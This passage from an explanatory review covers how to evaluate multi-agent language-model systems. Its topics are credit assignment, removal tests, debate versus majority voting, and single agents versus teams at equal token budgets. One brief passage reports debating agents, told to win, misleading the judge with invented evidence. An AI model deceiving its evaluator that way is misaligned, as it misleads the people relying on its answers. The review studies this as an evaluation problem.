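C3 also helped in training on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, where a two-agent team scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other methods with the same number of runs. The gains on three other benchmarks were not statistically significant. When the agents could write longer answers, the team trained with C3 averaged 65.3% over four benchmarks, only 2.3 points above the untrained team.

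The method worked less well in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues split the reruns of the opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the drafts in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. It was lower in longer chains mainly because the choice of opening message made less difference to the final score. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restated the problem. In a group of hundreds of agents, most individual messages would probably have credits too small to measure.

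### Replaceable agents and redundant agents

C3 compares a message with other messages that the same model might have written, so a useful message can get a low credit if it was easy to replace. Suppose a group succeeds 90% of the time with any of a planner's drafts and 20% of the time with no plan at all. Every draft gets a credit of zero, but removing the planner would lower the group's success rate by 70 percentage points.

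To find the 70 points, an evaluator has to remove the agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pair of models, one of which thinks about a problem before the other solves it. It compares the pair's result with the result when one of the two is missing. Removing one agent from a team of two leaves the other with only its own share of the budget, so the resulting credit also shows whether the pair beats the one-share baseline.

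In larger teams, the remaining agents may compensate for the one removed. Chen and colleagues deleted the planner's message in a chain of planner, solver and checker. They examined 52 mathematics questions on which the planner's message had an unusually strong effect on the final answer and different drafts of it led to different success rates. Even on these questions, deleting the message lowered the average success rate by only about 2 percentage points. The rate on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 20 points, though some of that is chance. The solver and checker could both read the original question, so they could often manage without a plan.

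Removal can also make an agent look more important than it is. The remaining agents may have instructions to work from a plan, and a missing plan could confuse them. Chen and colleagues checked one version of this by comparing an empty message with a placeholder with no useful content, and found no detectable difference. An evaluator could also rewrite the other agents' instructions for a smaller team, but then both the team and its instructions would change.

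A more basic problem is that, with redundancy, every member's credit can be zero even when the group was essential. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) studies "tightly coupled" tasks, in which a team gets no reward until some minimum number of agents coordinate. Suppose a task needs three agents and is worth 100 points. In a team of three, removing any member reduces the score to zero, so each gets a credit of 100 and the credits add up to 300. In a team of four, the other three can still do the task when one is removed, so all four get zero credit. A lone agent would have failed in both cases. Shapley methods in reinforcement learning avoid these totals by averaging over many coalitions, but they require many more comparisons.

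Removing one agent at a time is a poor test of whether a discovery needed a group. A large credit for one agent shows that the group depended on it, but that agent might have been the only one doing any work. Every agent can get zero credit when one agent would have been enough, but also when the discovery took three agents and the group had four. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to run smaller teams, or keep all the agents and cut the messages between them.

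### How much the others may adjust

The result of removing an agent also depends on how the remaining agents are allowed to respond. In the invented audit from earlier, the agent that found the flaw gets all the credit if an evaluator deletes its work and leaves the other four agents' work unchanged. It gets only 20 percentage points if the other four can divide the modules again. If they also get the missing agent's hour, they can read all 50 modules, and the missing agent gets no credit.

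Difference rewards and COMA hold the other agents' actions fixed, which suits working out what each agent contributed to one run. A safety team deciding whether to limit a group's size needs to know what a smaller group would do, so it should let the remaining agents reorganise. It should also report whether the smaller group had the same total budget. Yang and colleagues propose a compromise for language models, which is to replay the original log up to the removed agent's first turn and let the other agents write new messages from there. This saves computing time, but the agents keep any plan they made while they expected the missing member to take part.

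Replay also requires a log of everything that affects later messages, including the agents' memory, the results of their tool calls, and the decisions about who acts next. Without such a log, Chen and colleagues' guarantee that C3's credits are correct on average doesn't hold. If an agent has changed a server, the evaluator has to restore the server as well as the text. To rerun a break-in on a real network with one agent removed, an evaluator would first have to build a copy of the network as it was before the agents arrived.

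## Language models that debate compared with language models that only vote

Researchers who study multi-agent debate often cut the messages between agents instead of removing an agent. In a debate, several language models answer a question separately, read each other's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and usually finish with a majority vote. A vote on their first answers shows how much of the result comes from pooling alone.

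### What a vote achieves without contact

Suppose three voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and exactly two are right on 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such voters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. But if each of three voters is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

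The pooled independent baseline counts a success if any agent is right, so it is harder to beat than a vote. At least one of the three 70% voters is right on 97.3% of questions. On 18.9% of questions, one voter is right but the other two outvote it. An evaluator who can check answers, for example by running an exploit, should compare the group's accuracy with 97.3%. Without a checker, the vote is the fairer comparison, and most of the improvement discussion could bring would be on the 18.9% of questions where the right answer is outvoted.

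Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. If the three voters all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time, which is half the gain they would get by always answering independently. The majority's accuracy also depends on how the mistakes overlap. It would always be right if no two voters were ever wrong on the same question, but right only 55% of the time if mistakes always came in pairs, because two voters would then be wrong together on 45% of questions.

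For numerical predictions, Krogh and Vedelsby proved an exact relationship between accuracy and disagreement in 1994:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

When a group averages its members' predictions, the group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared difference between each prediction and the group average. For example, suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50%, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.117 and their disagreement is 0.027, so the averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof. Each member's error is the group's error plus the difference between that member's prediction and the group average. When these sums are squared and averaged,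 the cross terms cancel because the differences add up to zero.

In this form, the identity holds only for squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that a similar identity holds for other measures of error that can be split into bias and variance, including the logarithmic scores that forecasters often use. The identity does not apply to majority votes on right-or-wrong answers. In the example with paired mistakes, the voters disagreed on 45% of questions, yet the vote did worse than the average voter. The identity also compares the group only with its average member. The forecaster who said 90% had an error of 0.01, far lower than the group's.

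Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured the value of disagreement among models that never communicated. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only third best alone. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that other models could replace them. These are small differences on few questions, and the researchers chose the best team using the same questions. Still, they are a reason not to attribute a gain to conversation when it could come from mixing models.

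### Five agents, with and without an exchange

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of pooling answers from the effect of interaction on seven sets of questions. They ran five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and compared a vote on the first answers with debates of two, three and five rounds. In some debates each agent read the answers of all the others, in some each agent read the answers of only a few others, and in some a central agent combined the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen, using two-round debates in which every agent read all the others' answers.

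| Task | One agent | Vote, no exchange | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 |
| Completing a passage | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Common sense | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Picking the more helpful or harmless reply | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
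| Average | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |

With both Llama and Qwen, the vote was more accurate on average than any of the nine forms of debate. With Llama, a single agent averaged 62.0%, the best debate 69.9% and the vote 72.4%. With Qwen, debate's whole deficit in the table comes from the two mathematics tasks. On the other five tasks, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On those five tasks, Llama's vote beat the same form of debate by 1.4 points. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, one round of debate changed accuracy by at most a point in either direction.

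Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how the experimenter extracts the answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an answer-extraction program from earlier research. When Choi and colleagues made every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of the reported benefit of debate may therefore come from answers being easier for a program to read.

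### Why an exchange might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves an agent's expected chance of being right unchanged. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each agent raises an answer's weight by one for every agent that gave that answer.

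Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one. On average, three will answer correctly and two incorrectly. Adding these answers to each agent's weights gives 9 and 6, so the right answer still has 60% of the weight. Its share may go up or down in any one debate, but the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

The theorem is about one agent's chance of being right, which can stay the same while the vote's accuracy changes. In this example, a vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange and 67.5% after it. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents have all read the same answers and are now more likely to make the same mistake.

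Choi and colleagues' theorem depends on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the reasons for them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a theorem by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a vote if a good answer shared by one agent makes the others more likely to be right. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different things about how agents respond to what they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that expected accuracy can also rise in Choi and colleagues' model if training makes each agent's private criticism favour the right answer.

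Choi and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the theorem. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat on most tasks from the first round of debate to the fifth, but the first exchange lowered accuracy considerably in mathematics. Single Qwen agents got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while agents in the first round of debate averaged 54.0%. On GSM8K, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Counting answers can't explain these drops. Perhaps small models struggle to handle several long solutions at once.

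### Debate methods and step-by-step reasoning

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five published debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1). They compared each method with chain-of-thought, in which one agent is told to reason step by step. No method did significantly better than chain-of-thought in more than 13.9% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and one never did better. Depending on the method, debate did significantly worse in 28% to 78% of combinations.

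Sampling several chain-of-thought answers and voting, a method called self-consistency, usually did better still. The exceptions included the MATH benchmark, where two debate methods using GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% and 75.9%, compared with 74.0% for self-consistency. On a programming benchmark, one multi-agent method scored 85.6%, compared with 78.1% for chain-of-thought, but its agents could run their programs and see the results. The single agent could not do this.

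This comparison changed the prompt as well as whether agents saw each other's answers. Two of the debate methods did not ask agents to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved both. In 34 of 45 cases with GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a single agent that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a simple prompt can match a complicated debate, but weaker evidence about the effect of reading other agents' answers.

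Three of the five methods corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, while the other two made fewer changes of either kind. Counting both kinds of change is useful because a debate that alters hundreds of answers can have the same overall accuracy as one that alters none.

### Evidence that the exchange can help

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from multi-agent reasoning at comparable amounts of computation in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a paper from an ACL student workshop. They used Llama 3.1 70B in every role and tested it on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Besides debate, they tried mixture-of-agents, in which a layer of agents proposes answers, further layers combine and rewrite them, and one agent writes the final answer.

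| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chain-of-thought answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

Debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points, and mixture-of-agents beat it by 2.7. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points. The differences may be more precise than that, since every method answered the same questions, but 1.3 points is only 13 questions out of 1,000. Each figure is also the best from many configurations scored on those questions, which favours debate and mixture-of-agents because they have two settings to adjust and self-consistency has one. The evidence is stronger for mixture-of-agents than for debate, because its accuracy kept rising as the researchers added agents and layers together.

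In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of debate more directly by comparing votes before and after debate, starting from the same first answers. On average across four groups of four agents and five benchmarks, a vote on the first answers was right 76.1% of the time, or 76.5% when a judge model broke ties. After three rounds of debate, a vote with the judge breaking ties was right 78.5% of the time. The debate rounds therefore added about two points, and the judge accounted for little of the gain.

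They split the gain from debate into three parts:

gain = right answers recovered from a minority + newly found right answers − right majority answers spoiled

Of the three voters who are each right 70% of the time, exactly one has the right answer on 18.9% of questions, none does on 2.7%, and a majority does on 78.4%. Suppose debate leads the group to the right answer on 40% of the questions where only one voter had it and 10% of those where none did, but to a wrong answer on 5% of those where the majority was right. Accuracy then rises by 7.56 + 0.27 − 3.92 = 3.91 points. If the group instead switched to a wrong answer on 10% of the questions the majority had right, the whole gain would disappear. When the vote is already accurate, debate can easily do more harm than good, because the group has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

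Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents only count answers. They took questions on which a group had given both right and wrong answers, and gave an agent reasoning from which the stated answers had been removed. Correct reasoning moved the agent towards the right answer more than equally long incorrect reasoning moved it away. This held for both models and both sets of questions, although each test used only 50 questions. An agent that trusted everything it read would have moved equally in both directions, so these agents could partly tell good reasoning from bad.

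Agents also abandoned many right answers during debate. In one test, four slightly altered copies of the small model Qwen3-4B answered 300 exam questions. Before the debate, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of questions, and the vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. The debate therefore improved the result by four points if no one could check the answers, but an evaluator who could check every answer would have done better to keep the first ones.

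### Why the studies disagree

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Mistakes in arithmetic are often slips that lead different agents to different wrong numbers, so the right answer easily wins a vote. Qwen's vote scored 99% on arithmetic, so debate could hardly improve on it. On harder questions, the right answer is more often in a minority. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, found that agents' first answers varied more on harder benchmarks, and that debate tended to improve results more on them. Across individual questions, though, the variety of first answers barely correlated with the gain from debate (0.07 for one model and 0.02 for another).

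For debate to help, agents also have to recognise a good argument. Zhao and colleagues saw no benefit from debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting one with the newer Qwen3-4B. Most of the agents in Choi and colleagues' study were small models from 2024, so their results may underestimate what later models gain from debate. Better models don't guarantee a gain, however. With OLMo-3-7B on a mathematics benchmark, debate lowered accuracy even though a minority of agents had the right answer on 3% to 6% of questions.

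Mixing models can help because different models make different mistakes, but it is easy to choose too weak a baseline. When Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B, their simplest debate method averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% for Llama alone using the same method. But the mixed debate did not beat a single GPT-4o-mini agent reasoning step by step, which averaged 77.0%. The comparison also doesn't include a vote between the two models without debating, which could have produced some of the same gain.

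The instructions for the debate matter too. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) paired different models to look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. Choosing the right verdict whenever either model had reached it would have produced 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model made alone. But agents told to win the argument misled the debate's judge with invented evidence, and agents told to reach agreement dropped useful objections. Only a version that asked agents to supply missing evidence and admit the other side's correct points beat the better model on average.

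In Choi and colleagues' study, voting beat debate on average even though the vote used five answers and two rounds of debate among five agents take fifteen, so a difference in computation doesn't explain why debate did worse. Computation may help explain the later positive result, however. Wunderlich and colleagues found that self-consistency stopped improving at about ten samples, so extra computation was more useful for combining answers than for collecting more votes. They recommend self-consistency when the available computation is at most about three times that needed for one answer.

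The two studies may also disagree less than their main findings suggest. Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, and their averages imply it scored about 54% with chain-of-thought. Three of the four debate methods that they also ran with mixed models scored between 56% and 62% when every agent was Llama 3.1 70B. Both studies therefore found that debate could beat a single chain-of-thought answer with this model and benchmark, even though it usually did not in the wider comparison.

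### Cutting the exchange

The simplest communication ablation is to save each agent's first answer before it reads any others, let the group debate as usual, and then apply the same voting rule to the saved and final answers. Because both sides share the same first answers, a lucky start can't favour either one. The evaluator should read all the answers in the same way and count how many correct answers the debate recovered, newly found and spoiled. If a checker is available, the evaluator should compare the share of problems that at least one agent solved before the debate with the share that at least one agent solved after it.

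Stopping at the first answers also removes the agents' chance to revise. A further run should therefore let each agent revise its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. Without this run, the evaluator can't tell whether a gain came from reading other agents' answers or from revising. Extra revision may not help, since Wunderlich and colleagues found that an agent that repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

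This test is harder to run on agents that work together for hours, because they may exchange messages long before any of them has an answer. The evaluator then has to start two sets of agents from the same point, let only one set exchange messages, and repeat the comparison enough times to average out chance differences.

In nearly all of these debates, every agent had the same question and the same information. Agents searching a large program or network may each find facts that the others have never seen, and sharing such a fact can let another agent reach a solution it had no chance of reaching before. The finding that debate adds nothing to voting on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that communication would add nothing to a search.

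## One agent compared with a team on the same token budget

When a team of agents succeeds at a search, one agent with the team's whole token budget might have found the same thing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a system in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. For example, the team correctly listed the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. But Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web.

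These two numbers don't show what caused the gain. The 90.2% comes from a comparison in which the team could use far more tokens. *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work* quotes Anthropic's figures that an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The 80% comes from a different benchmark and is only a correlation. The same correlation would appear if extra tokens helped any agent, in which case a single agent with four times the budget might have matched the team. It would also appear if only a team could use that many tokens productively, for example because a single agent fills its context or stops early. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs the equal-budget baseline, a single agent given the whole group's budget.

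### Equal caps on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this comparison with four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in a row, and kept only the MuSiQue questions that need four. The agents had no search tools. Tran and Kiela tried five kinds of team:

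- Sequential: a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker does one step and passes on its output.
- Subtasks: a planner splits the question into independent parts, and workers solve them in parallel.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer separately and then criticise and correct each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

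In the first four designs, another agent produces the final answer from the others' work. Tran and Kiela capped the thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. The single agent could use the whole cap, while the team's workers split it equally. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

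| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every cap except the lowest, 100 tokens, where no system had room for useful reasoning. The teams led there partly because they exceeded the cap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sequential team used about 300 thinking tokens per question, by Google's count, and the single agent used 84.

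With a cap of 10,000 tokens, three kinds of team nearly caught up with the single agent, but they did so by using more of the budget. On FRAMES, the single Qwen agent stopped after an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, while the team with roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The equal cap therefore allowed unequal token use, which favoured the team in this case.

Actual token use was most similar for the single Qwen agent and the sequential team on MuSiQue with a 1,000-token cap. They used 916 and 907 tokens on average and scored 26.0% and 22.9%. Of the 1,175 questions, both got 209 right, only the single agent got another 96, and only the team got another 60. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 96 to 60 would happen about one time in 200. But because the team answered 60 questions that the single agent missed, its lower average doesn't show that one agent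 could have made every discovery the team made.

Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every token cap above 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is at least a partial exception. Debate beat the standard single agent at every cap, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens, but the debaters used about three times as many tokens. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering, it scored 45.5%, so a better prompt closed most of the gap.

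Gemini's token counts are also hard to trust. When the single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent ran on MuSiQue with a cap of 10,000 tokens, Google's interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. Tran and Kiela could therefore match the budgets they requested from Gemini but not the computation it did.

### What messages can lose

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team passes on. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the amount by which reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely answers. If the team computes M from C and from nothing else that bears on the answer, the data processing inequality says that

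I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Suppose four suspects are equally likely to have committed a crime, and the case file shows which one did. The file carries two bits of information about who did it. An agent reads the file and reports only that the culprit is one of two brothers, so its report carries one bit. A second agent that sees only this report can only guess between the brothers.

The inequality implies that the best possible use of C is at least as accurate as the best possible use of M, because anyone who has C could write the message M and then follow whatever rule the receiver of M would have followed.

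But real models don't make the best possible use of their context. Suppose C contains a very large number and the task is to find its smallest prime factor. The number determines the answer, so a message containing the factor adds no information in this sense. Yet a model could easily answer correctly from the message and fail with only the number. Models also overlook facts in long contexts, and a team that divides a long document into short parts may miss fewer of them.

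Tran and Kiela tested a version of this by damaging the agents' reasoning. They let Qwen reason for up to 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue questions, altered that reasoning, and had it answer from the altered text. With no damage, the single agent led the sequential team by 26.0% to 22.9%. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the team slightly ahead, but deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences gave the team no clear lead at any level of damage.

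The team's score hardly changed under random replacement, perhaps because each worker could start again from the short outputs of earlier steps. This result supports the idea that teams catch up when a single agent can't use its context well. But few real agents have most of their notes scrambled, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about long documents.

The inequality also stops applying when agents gather different evidence, because M then depends on things that were never in C. In the invented audit from earlier, five agents each read ten of 50 modules. Identifying the one flawed module among 50 takes 5.6 bits of information. An agent that has read only ten modules has, on average, 1.4 bits about where the flaw is. The messages of all five can carry the full 5.6 bits, more than any one agent's context contained. The inequality still applies if C is all five contexts combined.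 A single agent with five hours could read all 50 modules, so its practical limit is whether it can hold and use everything it reads.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* presents a theory of teams constrained by limited contexts, lossy messages and mistakes that agents share. It assumes that one agent's edge over chance grows with its budget x as x^β, and that a team's edge grows with its size N as N^s. Before either levels off, the team wins on an equal budget if s is greater than β. For example, if β is 0.2, doubling one agent's budget raises its edge by 15%. Doubling the number of weak voters can raise the edge of their majority by about 41% (s = 0.5) if they make mistakes independently and every message arrives intact. Shared mistakes and lost information lower s and can reverse the result. The paper tests these predictions only in simulations that follow the theory's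 assumptions, so evaluators would still have to measure β and s for real agents.

### Tasks that divide well and badly

If teams help mainly by gathering separate evidence, they should do best on tasks that split into parts. Kim and colleagues compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks that require tools, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations. In "independent" teams, agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or voting. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debate. "Hybrid" teams have both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks, where whole numbers are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

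| Task | One agent | Independent team | Best team that communicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% |

The best team's success rate in finance was 81% higher than the single agent's. In Minecraft crafting, teams had success rates 39% to 70% lower than the single agent's, depending on the kind of team. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a single agent solved 34.4%, an independent team 35.0% and a centralised team 27.8%. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

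Kim and colleagues explain the contrast using logs of the runs. A financial question may involve regulatory news, company filings and the effect on operations, and a separate agent can research each. To craft an item in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. The team used its budget on coordinating these few steps.

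Comparing the two team columns shows how much of the gain came from communication. In finance, independent agents already gained about 20 of the 28 percentage points, so most of the improvement did not require communication. On the other four tasks, the communicating team did much better than the independent one. That difference probably overstates the value of communication, because joining outputs without choosing among them is a poor way to pool separate work. An independent team that voted, or that ran a checker on each answer, would have been a stronger baseline.

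It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of steps, and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per unit of tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two had almost the same success rate, this implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses in Minecraft are stronger evidence against them than they would be if the budgets were equal, and their gains in finance are weaker evidence for them.

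### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting when a team will help. It comes from a regression of success on the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In the regression, extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises, and they stop helping once it reaches about 45%. The intuition is that a strong agent leaves a team little room for improvement, while the overhead of coordinating stays the same.

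The rule roughly fits the averages. Teams gained at least a little on the three benchmarks where single agents scored below 45%, and did worse on two of the three where single agents scored higher. But the rule doesn't predict the size of the gain, which was 81% in finance and 2% on command-line tasks, even though single agents scored about 35% on both. The type of task seems to matter more than the single-agent score.

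The statistics behind the threshold are weak, too. The equation divides the effect of adding agents by the rate at which that effect shrinks as the single agent improves. The effect is not distinguishable from zero, and the rate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from only six benchmarks. The tendency of systems to score higher on tasks where single agents score higher remains significant, but it doesn't show that teams stop helping.

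Chance can also produce this pattern. Suppose a single agent and a team would each solve 45% of tasks in the long run, and an evaluator tests both on 20 tasks. If the single agent happens to solve only seven, the team will typically appear to gain 10 percentage points, and if it happens to solve eleven, the team will typically appear to lose 10. When Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 pairs of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks each, it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15. Some of that success could come from this effect.

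Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this problem by measuring a model's ability and the team's gain on different tasks. They tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. In each team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database, and a third gave advice on policy. All three agents shared one budget of completion tokens, which covered everything they wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other. The budget was generous, at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

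The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. Single agents succeeded in 70% of conversations and teams in 39%, and teams ran out of tokens in 34%. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would help, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the team still lost one of these by 10 points and tied the other by using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. The rule was right in ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but the simpler prediction that a single agent always wins was also right in those ten.

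Yang and Shi also tested whether the extra planning or the division of work caused the losses. In three of the combinations, they gave one agent the team's token budget and its routine of planning and reviewing each move.

| Company and model | Plain single agent | Single agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| Phone company, GPT-5-nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
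| Airline, GPT-5-nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

In both phone company rows, the single agent that planned and reviewed did significantly better than the team, so the extra planning can't explain the whole loss. Dividing the work seems to be responsible, but this team divided it badly. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only 25% of its orders for changes exactly as written. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a trial with 18 orders, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with that fix. Their results are good evidence against this team but much weaker evidence against teams in general. Customer service is also hard to divide, because the customer supplies information one turn at a time.

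### What counts as the budget

The studies above limited different things, and a team that is within budget on one measure can be far over it on another.

| Budget | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Prompts, messages and final answers | Tran and Kiela gave one agent and the team equal caps |
| Completion tokens | Everything the agents read | Yang and Shi's teams typically used 3 to 6 times as many as one agent |
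| All tokens | Differences in price between reading and writing, and between models | Fu and colleagues' ChatEval team, described below, used 4.3 times as many as one agent |
| Money | Computation that the provider doesn't charge for | Yang and Shi's teams cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as one agent |
| Elapsed time | How many agents work at once | Anthropic's team finished complex queries in a tenth of the time |

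Whether the budget counts reading makes a large difference, because an agent rereads its instructions and the conversation every time it acts. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. If they had matched all tokens, most of the team's budget would have gone to reading the same text several times. Matching only completion tokens puts no limit on how much the team reads. Matching spending falls between the two, since providers charge less for reading than for writing, and less again for text they have recently processed.

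Elapsed time depends on the hardware as well as the agents. *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports a 90% reduction in research time, which requires subagents that run in parallel. When Yang and Shi ran a small model on a laptop that handled one request at a time, 150 conversations took the single agent about 6 hours and the team about 30 hours.

Average token use per agent can also be misleading. In experiments on building applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while the total kept rising as the team grew. An evaluator who looked only at the average could mistake a team that used more tokens overall for a more efficient one.

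In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) recorded all tokens without capping them. Their framework, BenchAgent, gives every system the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tools and scoring. They ran a single agent and six published team designs three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks.

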